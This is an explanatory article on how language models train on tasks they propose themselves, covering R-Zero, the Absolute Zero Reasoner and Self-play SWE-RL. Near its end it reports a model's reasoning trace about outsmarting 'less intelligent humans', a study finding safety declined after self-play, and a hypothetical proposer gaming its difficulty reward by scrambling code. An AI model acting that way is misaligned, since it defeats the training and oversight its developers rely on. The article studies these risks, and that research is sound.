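# Grounding self-proposed training tasks in documents, tools and executable environments

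## How a model sets its own training tasks, and what goes wrong without an outside check

In self-play, a language model learns from attempting training tasks that it wrote itself. A proposer writes the tasks and a solver attempts them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) based on the results. Often a single model fills both roles under different instructions. Researchers pursue self-play because good tasks are slow and expensive for people to write, and because an improving model eventually runs out of things to learn from any fixed set. But a model working only from its own knowledge can write a question, attach a wrong answer to it, and then train on that answer. The usual remedy is grounding, which makes a task's content, validity or answer depend on something outside the weights, such as a Python interpreter, a software repository,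 a collection of documents or a search engine.

### Learning from answers a program can check

Most of this work builds on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, and a program compares the attempt with a known answer or runs a test on it, then assigns a reward, usually 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training then makes output like the rewarded attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), the published recipe for a family of open models, introduced RLVR as a named stage of training. *LongZero* (2026) described it as "the standard recipe for reasoning".

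A lone reward of 1 carries little information, since the problem may have been trivial. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, therefore has the model make several complete attempts at the same problem, called rollouts, and compares them with one another. Each rollout receives a score called its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

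If two of the eight rollouts in a group are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.62 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.54. The update makes the text of the two correct rollouts more probable and the text of the other six less probable.

If all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and there is nothing to reinforce. So a task with a pass rate (the share of rollouts marked correct) of 0 or 1 uses as much computation as any other but gives the model nothing to learn from. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) gives the chance of such a wasted group as p^G + (1−p)^G, where p is the model's probability of solving the problem and G is the number of rollouts. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% for a problem the model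 solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves 95% of the time. Before any training, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, scored either zero or eight out of eight on 51.4% of a pool of 37,970 mathematics problems.

Problems that teach the model nothing may still change its weights. GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that this penalty dominates the update on such problems. The penalty restrains the model without making it more capable.

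A common fix is to discard such problems. *DAPO* (2025), another open training system, samples more problems than it needs and drops those with a pass rate of 0 or 1. It also reports that the number of problems the model always solves keeps growing during training. A fixed problem set therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, which is much of the reason for using a proposer that can write new problems at the right difficulty.

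### Propose, check, solve, update

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version of the loop. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input for it, and the task is to predict what the program will print. A task must pass a validity check before the solver trains on it. In this loop, an interpreter runs the program twice and admits the task only if both runs succeed and print the same thing. The solver then makes a group of rollouts on an admitted task, and each rollout earns a reward. Finally, GRPO updates both roles, the solver based on whether its predictions were right and the proposer based on how hard its task turned out to be.

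If the proposer were rewarded only when the solver failed, impossible tasks would score highest, and if it were rewarded only when the solver succeeded, trivial ones would. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual compromise, a difficulty reward of p(1−p), where p is now the solver's measured pass rate. This reward is zero when the solver always fails or always succeeds, and highest when it succeeds half the time. When the solver's rewards are 0 or 1, p(1−p) is also the variance of the group's rewards, so the proposer is rewarded most for tasks that give GRPO a training signal.

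Programs that set their own training tasks predate language models. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, described a program that searches for a new task together with a modified solver. It accepts the pair only after demonstrating that the old solver fails the task and that the modified one solves it and can still do everything learned before. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, split one agent into two, Alice and Bob. Alice sets a task by carrying it out, such as moving through a maze and flipping switches, and Bob must repeat what Alice did or undo it. Alice's reward increases with the time Bob takes minus the time Alice took.

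Both designs have a built-in check. When Bob must reach the state that Alice has just reached from the same starting point, Alice has already shown that the task is possible. A language model that writes a mathematics question has not shown that the question can be answered. It can write a fluent question that has no answer, or one whose answer it does not know.

### R-Zero: the solver's own votes as the answer key

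In ungrounded self-play, the model alone supplies both the tasks and their answers. The best-known example is *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a system for mathematics that starts from two copies of one base model, a "challenger" (the proposer) and a solver. It uses no human-written questions, answer key or code interpreter.

In each iteration, the challenger first trains against a frozen solver. It then writes 8,000 candidate questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the gold answer used to grade the solver in training. The challenger's instructions also ask it for a final answer, but the labels come from the solver's vote. A question stays in the training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the gold answer. The solver then trains on the remaining questions. Since the true pass rate is unknown, the challenger's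 difficulty reward uses the rate of agreement instead. The reward is 1 − 2|a − ½|, where a is the share of answers that match the most common one.

Most of a model's rollouts can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the question is how many ways a club of five members can choose a president and a secretary, with nobody holding both posts. The correct answer is 20. Of eight rollouts, five treat the two posts as interchangeable and give 10, two give 20, and one gives 25. The majority vote makes 10 the gold answer, so the recorded pass rate is 62.5%, although the real one is 25%. The recorded rate is well within the range R-Zero keeps, and the challenger receives a reward of 0.75 out of a possible 1 for the question.

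If the solver trains on this label and its rollouts split the same way, each of the five wrong rollouts gets an advantage of +0.72 and each of the two correct ones gets −1.21. With the true answer as the key, the correct ones would have gotten +1.62, as in the earlier example. The update pushes the model away from the right method and toward the mistake, so on later questions of the same type more rollouts will make that mistake and the wrong answer will win by a larger majority. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that consensus is not independent evidence of correctness and can entrench whichever wrong answer was common at the start.

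Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions after each of the first three iterations and compared the voted labels with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they assumed were always right. The labels were correct 79% of the time after the first iteration, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. The questions also became harder. The solver from the first iteration got 59% of the first batch right and 47% of the third. The difficulty reward is partly responsible for the decline in label quality, because it steers the challenger toward questions on which the solver's answers disagree, where a vote is least reliable.

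An appendix to the same paper reports label accuracy for the same 4-billion-parameter model with Google's Gemini as the grader. It falls from 71.0% to 56.2%, 48.8% and, after a fourth iteration, 42.2%. Either grader can be wrong, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but accuracy falls with both.

R-Zero nevertheless works at first. Three iterations raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on mathematics benchmarks by 6.49 points, to 49.07. After the fourth, the average fell to 46.52. Huang and colleagues argue that incorrect labels did not cause the fall, or at least were not the main cause, because no single error rate sets off the decline. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with fewer than half correct. They suspect that training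 only on self-made data also reduces the model's diversity.

### Hallucinated, unverifiable and repetitive tasks

A hallucinated task rests on a false premise or carries a wrong gold answer. Examples are the club question with 10 as its gold answer and a request for the largest prime number divisible by four. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), whose *SPICE* system draws its questions from documents, argue that such errors compound because the model trains on its own mistakes and then writes the next round of questions. They also argue that ungrounded loops stall because the proposer and solver have the same knowledge, so the questions contain little that is new to the solver. An experiment with R-Zero fits this second argument. When Huang and colleagues made one model play both roles, label accuracy after the first iteration was 63.4%, compared with 71.0% for two separately trained copies, and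 the single model's mathematics score peaked at that iteration and then declined. They attribute this to overconfidence, but did not test that explanation separately.

A task can be sensible and still be unverifiable, meaning that the training system has no reliable way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. A request for a moving short story is an obvious example, and Huang and colleagues concede that R-Zero does not extend easily to creative writing or dialogue. Less obviously, code tasks can be unverifiable too. In experiments by Pu and colleagues, the proposer, without a validity check, came to write programs whose output depended on hash randomization (which can change the order in which Python prints a set), on how the machine displays decimals, or on side effects. The interpreter still returns an output for such a program but may return a different one on the next run, so a solver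 can lose its reward for predicting an output that another run would have produced.

Repetitive tasks may have sound premises and correct answers and still be of little use. R-Zero penalizes repetition, and removing the penalty lowered its mathematics average from 49.07 to 45.76. But the penalty measures only word overlap, and only among questions in the same batch. A question about chickens and rabbits and another about cars and wheels share few words but need the same calculation. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge whether each new R-Zero question was equivalent in meaning to any of its three nearest neighbours from earlier iterations. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% during training, although the falling penalty suggested growing variety. By the fifth iteration the 4-billion-parameter model was back at 42.9, almost exactly where it had started. Researchers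 call this narrowing, together with the loss of performance that follows, collapse.

Li and colleagues' remedy also provides evidence about what causes the failure. They kept the majority-vote labels but penalized new questions for resembling any earlier one, comparing questions by the procedure needed to solve them instead of by their wording. They also mixed some old questions back into training. The same base model then improved through all five iterations and reached 52.59. Wrong labels alone therefore did not make the loop fail within five iterations, and repetition looks like the more immediate cause. Repetition can also be at least partly remedied without documents or an interpreter, although the method uses two other pretrained models to measure similarity. Five iterations are too few to show whether the remedy would keep working for fifty.

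### What an outside source can supply

Grounding can provide material for tasks that the proposer would not have produced from its own weights. It can also provide a validity check and the gold answer. Papers tend to group these three functions under words like "verified", but a system can have any one without the others, and which ones it has matters.

The clearest evidence comes from Pu and colleagues, who varied the validity check and the source of the answers separately. The starting model predicted program output correctly about 14% of the time. With the check on, all three training runs improved to between 67% and 71%. Two of those runs reached 67% even though they rewarded the solver only for agreeing with its other rollouts, not for being correct. With the check off, the training pool was full of ambiguous programs, and all four runs ended below 1%, including two that based the solver's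 reward on the interpreter's actual output.

They then repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every program returns one definite integer. Without the check, the runs with true answers ended at 50% and 58%, close to their starting point of 53%, while the runs rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%. The language's design served the same purpose as the check. Both experiments cover only output prediction, a narrow kind of task, and neither tests the value of new content. They do show that having a correct answer key does not remove the need to screen the tasks.

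The seven kinds of grounded system differ in which of the three they take from outside:

- A Python interpreter, as in *Absolute Zero* (2025), supplies the validity check and the gold answer but no content, since the model invents the programs.
- A software repository can supply all three: existing code to break, tests that confirm the break, and the same tests to judge the repair.
- A document corpus, as Liu and colleagues use it, supplies content and the gold answer, which the proposer extracts from the text. Their validity check covers only whether the question is well formed, so a misread passage can still produce a wrong key.
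- Where documents serve open-ended tasks, they supply the content, and grading criteria replace the single gold answer. In the system called SCOPE, according to Yang and colleagues, a frozen copy of the base model writes those criteria and applies them, so the judgement is outside the training loop but not outside what the model already knew.
- A search engine supplies content and also evidence, in the pages it retrieves, against which the system can test a proposed answer.
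- Tool definitions, which list the functions an agent may call and the arguments they take, let a program check that a proposed call is legal. They do not say which call is the right response to a request, so that part of the gold answer still has to come from the model.
- When the model writes a whole environment as code, running the code shows whether it works and computes the outcome of each attempt. The content and the rules for success are the model's own, and an interpreter will execute a badly conceived rule as faithfully as a good one.

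## Tasks checked by running Python (Absolute Zero Reasoner)

The Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), introduced by Zhao, Wu and colleagues in *Absolute Zero*, uses one language model to both propose and solve tasks. Every task is a question about a short program. A Python interpreter runs the program to find the right answer, whereas R-Zero relies on the solver's own votes. The interpreter is equally reliable whether or not the model can follow the program.

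### Three tasks from one program

Each task is built from a triplet: a program, an input, and the output the program returns for that input. For example, the program could be a function that returns x × x, with 3 as the input and 9 as the output. AZR withholds one of the three, and the solver has to work it out from the other two. The three task types are called deduction, abduction and induction, after kinds of reasoning.

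In deduction, the solver sees the function and the input 3 and must predict the output, 9. The marking program compares values, not text, so an answer that lists the members of a set in a different order still counts as correct.

In abduction, the solver sees the function and the output 9 and must find an input that produces it. The stored input is 3, but the marking program runs the function on the solver's answer and checks only whether the result is 9, so −3 also earns the full reward. Comparing answers with the stored input would mark some correct ones wrong, because many programs return the same output for several inputs.

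In induction, the solver must write the function itself. The proposer starts from an existing program and writes ten inputs for it, along with a short message to the solver, and the interpreter computes the ten outputs. The solver sees the message and five of the input–output pairs. Its program must also reproduce the other five pairs, so a list of rules such as "if the input is 3, return 9" fails. The proposer includes the message because five examples never determine a function. For example, a function that squares every number below 1,000 and returns 0 for the rest would fit the same small examples as one that squares every number.

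In all three types, the proposer supplies programs and inputs but never outputs, so if the model is mistaken about what its own program does, the mistake does not enter the answer key.

### The validity check

A proposed program and input must pass three tests before the solver trains on them. The program must run without an error and return a value. It must not use any package on a banned list. Two calls with the same input must return equal values.

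The banned list includes `subprocess` for safety, because it can start other programs on the machine, and `random`, `time` and `datetime` for repeatability, because their results can change between calls. The list does not isolate the program from the computer that runs it, and Zhao and colleagues recommend an outside service such as E2B for safer execution.

The Absolute Zero paper defines a valid program as one that returns the same output every time it runs, but checks this with only two runs to save computation. A program that returns its usual value 99% of the time would still pass about 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99). Catching it with 95% probability would take about 300 runs. The two-run check probably does little damage, since the stored answer for such a program is almost always the usual value, which a careful solver would also predict.

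An unpredictable program can pass the check every time, because the code in the paper's appendix makes both calls within the same Python process. The hash randomization that caused trouble for Pu and colleagues comes from a random number that Python picks at startup, so the order of text strings in a set stays the same until that process ends but may differ in the next one. For example, a function that puts "red", "green" and "blue" into a set and returns whichever comes out first will pass the check, although nobody could work out the answer from the code.

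### Rewarding tasks the solver sometimes fails

The solver attempts each new task eight times to estimate its pass rate. The proposer's reward is 1 minus that rate, except that a task the solver never passes earns 0. A task passed once in eight attempts earns 0.875, one passed seven times earns 0.125, and one passed every time earns 0. A proposal that fails the validity check counts as a badly formatted answer, so the proposer loses 1 point.

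Unlike the p(1−p) reward, this one keeps rising as tasks get harder, then drops to zero when all eight attempts fail. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe it as favoring tasks of moderate difficulty, and the small number of attempts makes that roughly true. If the solver's real chance of success is p, the proposer can expect

expected reward = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

where the second term allows for the chance that every attempt fails. The expected reward peaks at about 0.65, when p is about 0.26. A task that the solver passes 5% of the time has an expected reward of only 0.29, because eight attempts usually miss the rare success. With 64 attempts, the best-rewarded task would be one that the solver passes only about 6% of the time. So the number of attempts, which looks like a technical setting, partly determines how hard the tasks become.

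The tasks do become harder as training proceeds. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, collected 800 deduction questions from different points in an AZR run and had a trained and an untrained 7-billion-parameter model answer each one eight times. Later questions had lower pass rates and got longer answers. They also tried replacing AZR's reward with R-Zero's, which is highest when the pass rate is one half. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. This difference is too small to show that AZR's formula is generally better, but the result doesn't support the idea that a proposer should aim for a pass rate of one half.

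AZR also updates the model differently from the GRPO systems described earlier. Its settings call for one rollout per task in the update, so it can't compare several attempts at the same task. Instead, it compares each reward with the batch average for the same role and task type, which gives six separate averages. A correct answer to an easy deduction task therefore still has a positive advantage if the solver got other deduction tasks in the batch wrong. This means easy tasks do change the weights, but mostly by reinforcing what the model can already do.

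### The task buffer and the seed program

AZR keeps valid triplets in a buffer, including those that earned the proposer no reward. When the proposer writes a deduction or abduction task, its instructions include six random past triplets and a request for something different. For an induction task, AZR takes the program from the buffer. When too few new tasks pass the check to fill a training batch, AZR adds old ones from the buffer.

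The buffer starts empty, so before training starts, the model writes proposals until it has accumulated 256 valid triplets. Its only initial example is a seed program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could start without it.

The Absolute Zero paper describes the method as using no external data, which is accurate for the training tasks. But people still influenced which tasks the model wrote, because their instructions to the proposer call for multi-step reasoning and suggest trees, graphs, dynamic programming and backtracking as material. The model also draws on what it learned about code in pretraining.

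In one test, filling the initial buffer with problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, gave higher coding scores early on. The scores then leveled off at about the same point as in the standard version, and mathematics scores ended lower. How AZR chooses examples from the buffer may matter more than what the buffer starts with. When the researchers favored recent triplets instead of drawing evenly from the whole buffer, they saw signs of possible collapse.

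### Gains in code and mathematics

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three code-writing benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. They averaged the scores within each group, then averaged the two results to get an overall score. The overall score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model specialized in programming, rose from 40.2 to 50.4 after training. Its code average rose by 5.0 points and its mathematics average by 15.2, although the training contained only tasks about programs.

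Three of the mathematics benchmarks are small. The 2024 AIME, an American competition exam, has 30 problems, so an increase from 6.7% to 20.0% means four more correct answers. The increase from 54.0 to 72.6 on MATH500 is better evidence that the improvement is real, because that benchmark has 500 problems.

The overall score of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable 7-billion-parameter model trained on human-curated problems, but the two models had different starting points. Starting from the same plain Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 48.6 with 57,000 curated problems, while AZR reached 46.8. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored about the same as AZR, at 46.7, and the paper lists a million supervised examples and 150,000 reinforcement learning pairs for its training. Self-proposed puzzles did not beat curated problems from an equal start, but they came close,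 which is impressive given that nobody had to write them.

The transfer from code to mathematics is harder to attribute to other causes. Six models trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Four of them started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 37.0, so they had less room to improve. The other two started from the same coder model as AZR and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, far less than AZR's 15.2. The paper does not establish why AZR's puzzles transfer better. Tracing a program may be practice at step-by-step work, and AZR's answers did get longer during training, especially on abduction tasks, where it tried one input after another.

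Larger coder models gained more, as the table shows. The averages for the plain 14-billion-parameter model are calculated from its individual benchmark scores, using the same method as the other averages.

| Starting model | Code, before and after | Mathematics, before and after | Overall, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
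| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.5 → 58.2 | 28.7 → 41.9 | 42.1 → 50.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The overall gains for the three coder models, from smallest to largest, are 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Zhao and colleagues take this as an encouraging sign for larger models, but the upward trend comes entirely from mathematics. The coding gains are 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points. Among the plain models, doubling the size raised the overall gain only from 7.0 to 8.0 points. Size is also not the only factor, since Llama-3.1-8B gained just 3.2 points despite being slightly larger than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. A model has to be reasonably good at programming before it can write useful programs for itself, and Llama started with a code average of only 28.5.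 Chae and colleagues argue that this training does not take a model beyond what it could already do with enough attempts.

### Training the proposer matters less than showing it examples

To find which parts of the design produced the gains, Zhao and colleagues removed them one at a time, using the plain Qwen2.5-7B model. The full system scored 46.8 overall, up from 39.8 before training. It scored 45.4 without rewards for the proposer role and 43.8 without past triplets in the proposer's instructions. Nearly all of the drop to 43.8 came from mathematics, where the score fell from 38.4 to 33.1.

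The version that rewarded only the solver kept 5.6 of the 7.0 points gained. Its proposer still changed during training, because both roles share one set of weights. Directly training the proposer to write tasks of the right difficulty added only 1.4 points, while showing it six old tasks and asking for a different one added 3.0. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the examples help the proposer cover a wider range of programs, and they acknowledge that proposer training may not be the most critical part of the system.

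The variety of task types also matters. Removing induction lowered the overall score to 43.8. Training on deduction alone lowered it to 43.3, though this still produced half the total gain.

A later experiment also indicates that the proposer's reward has little effect. *CompassPlay* (2026) reran AZR on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with a somewhat different set of benchmarks. The model started at 46.6 in coding and 40.5 in mathematics. Three runs with AZR's difficulty reward averaged 56.9 and 47.7, while a single run that trained only the solver, without that reward, reached 55.0 and 48.0. Training only the solver therefore produced most of the coding gain and all of the mathematics gain. The solver-only result is somewhat uncertain because it comes from one run, but it is consistent with the earlier ablation.

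One possible reason is that two tasks with the same pass rate can teach very different things. A solver might fail half the time on a program with a tedious list of text replacements, and half the time on one that needs a clever search. AZR rewards the proposer equally for both. *CompassPlay* instead compares the direction in which training on a task would move the solver's weights with the direction produced by 32 human-written mathematics problems and their solutions. The closer the match, the higher the reward. Average scores rose to 58.4 in coding and 50.4 in mathematics. The mathematics results varied widely among the three runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The method also depends on the 32 problems as a second outside source, because an interpreter cannot determine what kind of progress to reward.

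### A correct output can belong to a poor task

Running a program establishes what it returns for a particular input, but not whether the question is worth asking or whether the program does what its author intended. For example, in an abduction task from the appendix to *Absolute Zero*, the proposer describes a demanding puzzle in which a function rebuilds a matrix from a jumbled list, and its code is full of comments about zigzag and "hill-climbing" patterns. But the code uses only the list's length and never reads its values, so any list of twenty items gives the recorded output. The answer key is correct, and the solver still has to do some arithmetic to find the number twenty, but the code doesn't perform the matrix reconstruction that was supposed to make the task difficult.

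The proposer sometimes declared a variable outside the function that revealed the input the solver was supposed to find. Zhao and colleagues wrote a procedure to remove such variables, but performance fell, so they left the variables in during training. They suggest that removing them may have made the proposer's reward misleading, because the solver was then working on a slightly different program from the one the proposer wrote. Another possibility they give is that the solver may learn something from reasoning toward an answer even when it can see it.

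Comments in the code raised a similar problem. They often explained what a program did, which seemed to make the solver's task too easy. But removing them caused a significant drop in performance. The researchers suggest that comments work as hints that make otherwise impossible tasks solvable. A task whose comments seem to give too much away may therefore sometimes be better for training than one without them. Running the code can't show which tasks are better for training, and the system's designers couldn't reliably tell either.

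The researchers also tried to make tasks progressively harder by asking the proposer to build new programs out of earlier ones, but this failed more clearly. The proposer often wrote a function that only called the old program and returned its result. Such a program is valid and can even have a respectable pass rate if the old one was difficult, but it adds nothing new.

The check on the solver is also limited, because it covers only the final answer. In another example from the appendix, a Llama model must predict whether a function that tests if a string starts with "code" returns True or False for "cookie". The model's explanation gets the contents of two variables wrong and at one point concludes that the test succeeds, yet the model correctly answers False. Zhao and colleagues present this as a sign that the model had become better at tracking the state of a program, but the explanation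 reads more like a confused guess. Training on such an answer reinforces the faulty reasoning along with the right result. Guessing also distorts the proposer's reward, because a solver that picks True or False at random passes about half the time, which makes the task look moderately difficult regardless of what the program does.

### A worrying trace and a measured decline in safety

At training step 132, while planning a new task, the Llama-3.1-8B version of AZR set out to design a "ludicrous and convoluted" function that would be extremely hard to predict. Its stated aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They report several instances of concerning reasoning from the same model but do not say how often it occurred.

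The trace is weak evidence that the model had acquired a dangerous goal. The proposer's instructions are to write a difficult puzzle for a "test subject", and they describe the result as an I.Q. test. Boasting about outsmarting people is close to what these instructions encourage. Still, nobody reviewed each task as the model wrote it, and the validity check covers only the code, not the reasoning behind it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address how to manage such a system safely, and conclude that this kind of self-play still needs human oversight.

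Later tests give a stronger reason for concern. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared the released 7- and 14-billion-parameter AZR models with the models they were trained from. They used benchmarks to measure how often each model responded safely to harmful requests and, for the coder models, how often it refused to write risky code. Every model was less safe after self-play. They then repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, so the result is probably not due to an unlucky final checkpoint. It remains unclear whether self-proposed tasks caused the decline or whether any long period of reinforcement learning on code would have the same effect. Training the same models on human-written coding problems for the same number of steps would help to distinguish these explanations.

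## Bugs planted and repaired in real repositories (Self-play SWE-RL)

The Absolute Zero Reasoner learns only from programs it can invent. To explain this limitation, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, imagine a person with only a Python interpreter, who could master Python but could not learn most of what real codebases contain. Their system, Self-play SWE-RL (SSR), therefore takes its material from software repositories, which hold the code, tests and past changes for each project. One model plants bugs in these repositories and learns to repair them.

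### Planting a bug

SSR starts from a Docker image containing a repository and the software it needs to run. The model isn't told which tests exist, how to run them or what language the project uses. Acting as the proposer, the model explores the repository with a command line and a text editor. It chooses tests that cover several code files and works out a command that runs them in under 90 seconds, leaving out any test that already fails.

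The proposer then breaks the code. It is instructed either to delete substantial pieces of code or to undo an earlier fix from the project's history. It must also repair anything that would stop the program from running, so that the bug is more than a syntax error.

Suppose the repository runs an online shop. One line in `pricing.py` stops a price from falling below zero after a discount. A line in `codes.py` converts discount codes to lower case, so that both SAVE15 and save15 work. The proposer deletes both lines. A test that takes 15 dollars off a 10-dollar item now gets −5 instead of 0, and a test that enters SAVE15 finds no discount.

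The proposer then hides the bug by weakening the tests. The price test now checks only that the result is a number, and the code test tries only save15, so both pass again. This imitates a bug that a project's tests have missed. The proposer submits five files:

- `test_script.sh` runs the chosen tests.
- `test_parser.py` converts the output into a pass or fail for each test.
- `test_files.txt` lists the test files that SSR will restore to their original versions before grading a repair.
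- `bug_inject.diff` records the code changes that create the bug, here the two deleted lines.
- `test_weaken.diff` records the changes to the tests that hide it.

### Seven consistency checks

SSR runs the submitted files and accepts the bug only if all of these conditions hold:

- Every listed test file exists in the original repository, and the list includes every file that the weakening patch changes.
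- The parser reliably produces a pass or fail for each test.
- The test script runs on the original code and produces at least a set number of passing tests.
- The bug changes at least a set number of code files.
- At least a set number of tests that passed on the original code fail after the bug goes in.
- Some of those failing tests pass once the weakening patch is applied.
- Every changed file contributes to the bug. SSR restores one file at a time, leaving the rest of the bug in place, and at least one failing test must then pass.

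The shop bug meets the last condition because restoring `pricing.py` fixes the price test and restoring `codes.py` fixes the code test. If the proposer had also changed a file that no test depends on, SSR would have rejected the bug. The same check also rejects some genuine bugs, such as one in which two files each break the same test and no other, because restoring either file alone leaves the test failing.

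### Repairing the bug and rewarding both roles

SSR prepares the solver's copy of the repository by applying the bug and the weakened tests. It also deletes the project's history so that the solver can't look up the original code there. The solver receives the weakening patch in reverse, with a fixed instruction to make the code pass the improved tests. In the shop example, the reversed patch shows that the price should be 0 and that SAVE15 should work, but not which lines are missing.

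When the solver submits a repair, SSR restores the original test files, so the solver can't raise its reward by changing the tests. The reward is +1 if all the specified tests pass and −1 otherwise. Every planted bug has at least one repair, because the original code passed these tests.

The solver typically makes eight attempts at each bug. If s is the share that succeed, the proposer's reward is

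- −1 if the bug fails any consistency check,
- −0.8 if the bug is valid but s is 0 or 1,
- 1 − 1.8s in all other cases.

If two of eight attempts repair the shop, s is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.55. For valid bugs, this formula is AZR's reward multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8, so it favors the same level of difficulty. The practical difference is that SSR scores invalid proposals only 0.2 below valid bugs that are always or never fixed, whereas the gap in AZR is a full point.

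SSR also turns failed repairs into new bugs. For example, one attempt might restore the minimum price but convert discount codes to upper case, although the shop stores them in lower case, so that neither SAVE15 nor save15 works. SSR applies this faulty repair to the broken repository and asks the solver to try again with the same tests. Wei and colleagues call the result a higher-order bug and argue that it resembles the mistakes developers make while writing code. They reuse failures only once because further rounds would be more likely to duplicate existing bugs.

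### Improvement on real software issues

Wei and colleagues trained Code World Model, Meta's 32-billion-parameter coding model, from a version that had not yet had reinforcement learning. Each run lasted 150 training steps and used 512 GPUs, 448 of them only to generate attempts. The team tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real software issues checked by people, and on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 issues are more complex.

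Scores rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Comparisons on SWE-bench Verified typically have a standard error of about 2 points, so the gain there is well beyond noise.

The paper compares SSR with the same base model trained in the same repositories on issue descriptions written or curated by people, with the matching tests and test commands. SSR stayed ahead on both benchmarks throughout training. This is impressive because the benchmarks consist of written issues, a kind of task that only the comparison model had trained on. But the result covers one base model and one collection of human data, so it does not show that planted bugs are generally better training data than human-written issues.

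Other groups found smaller gains when they used their own versions of SSR as a baseline for new methods. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 36,000 tasks over three iterations. SSR raised the model's score by 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. On the same budget, an adapted version of R-Zero ended 0.8 points below the starting model on SWE-bench Verified, while an adapted Absolute Zero peaked at a gain of 2.4 points and ended at 1.8. Tasks checked by tests in a real repository were therefore much more useful here than tasks marked by majority vote.

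In *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which started from only 101 issues, SSR raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 27.7% to 29.1%. Repeated evaluations varied by about 1.3 points, so this may not be a real improvement. Neither group had an incentive to tune SSR carefully, and both worked on a much smaller scale than Wei and colleagues, so these results don't refute the original ones. But they suggest that the gain depends heavily on the model, the repositories and the amount of training.

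### Which parts of the design matter

When Wei and colleagues simply asked the proposer to plant a bug, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Asking it to delete larger pieces of code gave better results, and mixing deletions with reversals of past code changes worked best.

The model also had to keep training in both roles. A model trained only to plant bugs became worse at fixing real ones, and a model trained only to repair a saved collection of bugs from earlier self-play runs did worse than one that kept planting new bugs as it learned.

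The difficulty reward mattered much less. Performance barely changed when the researchers rewarded the proposer only for passing the consistency checks. This agrees with the AZR results, in which training the proposer added little. Wei and colleagues suggest that the proposer can learn too little from a single noisy success rate about what made a bug hard.

Many valid bugs are still too hard or too easy for training. Liang and colleagues examined 63 planted bugs with four repair attempts each. Only 13 had both successes and failures, while 47 were never fixed and 3 always were, so 79% provided no learning signal for GRPO. A stronger model fixed 17 of the 47 unsolved bugs at least once, so those 17 were difficult for the solver but not unreasonable.

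Measuring difficulty is also slow, because one repair attempt can take tens of minutes. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaced these attempts during proposer training with a small classifier that predicts a bug's difficulty from a language model's internal activity. On repositories not used in training, the share of proposals at the intended difficulty rose from 9.8% to 19.6%. Given the SSR result, it is unclear how much a higher share would help the solver.

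Wei and colleagues describe how a highly skilled proposer could earn the highest possible reward while the solver learned nothing. It would make the program fail at random and scramble the codebase so thoroughly that the solver could not find the cause. A less extreme proposer could keep to one narrow type of bug and make it harder as the solver improves. Both strategies are theoretical, but because of them Wei and colleagues recommend using many varied repositories and stopping the proposer's training before it discovers its best strategy.

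### Tests in place of a written issue

Programmers usually learn about a bug from a written report, which may be vague or incomplete. SSR's solver instead gets the exact tests its repair must pass. Wei and colleagues chose this design because a program can run a test but cannot easily judge whether a written description is clear and accurate. When they had the model write reports, the results copied the tests, made little sense or converged on the same pattern. They blame the model's limited writing ability and a reward that did not encourage quality or variety.

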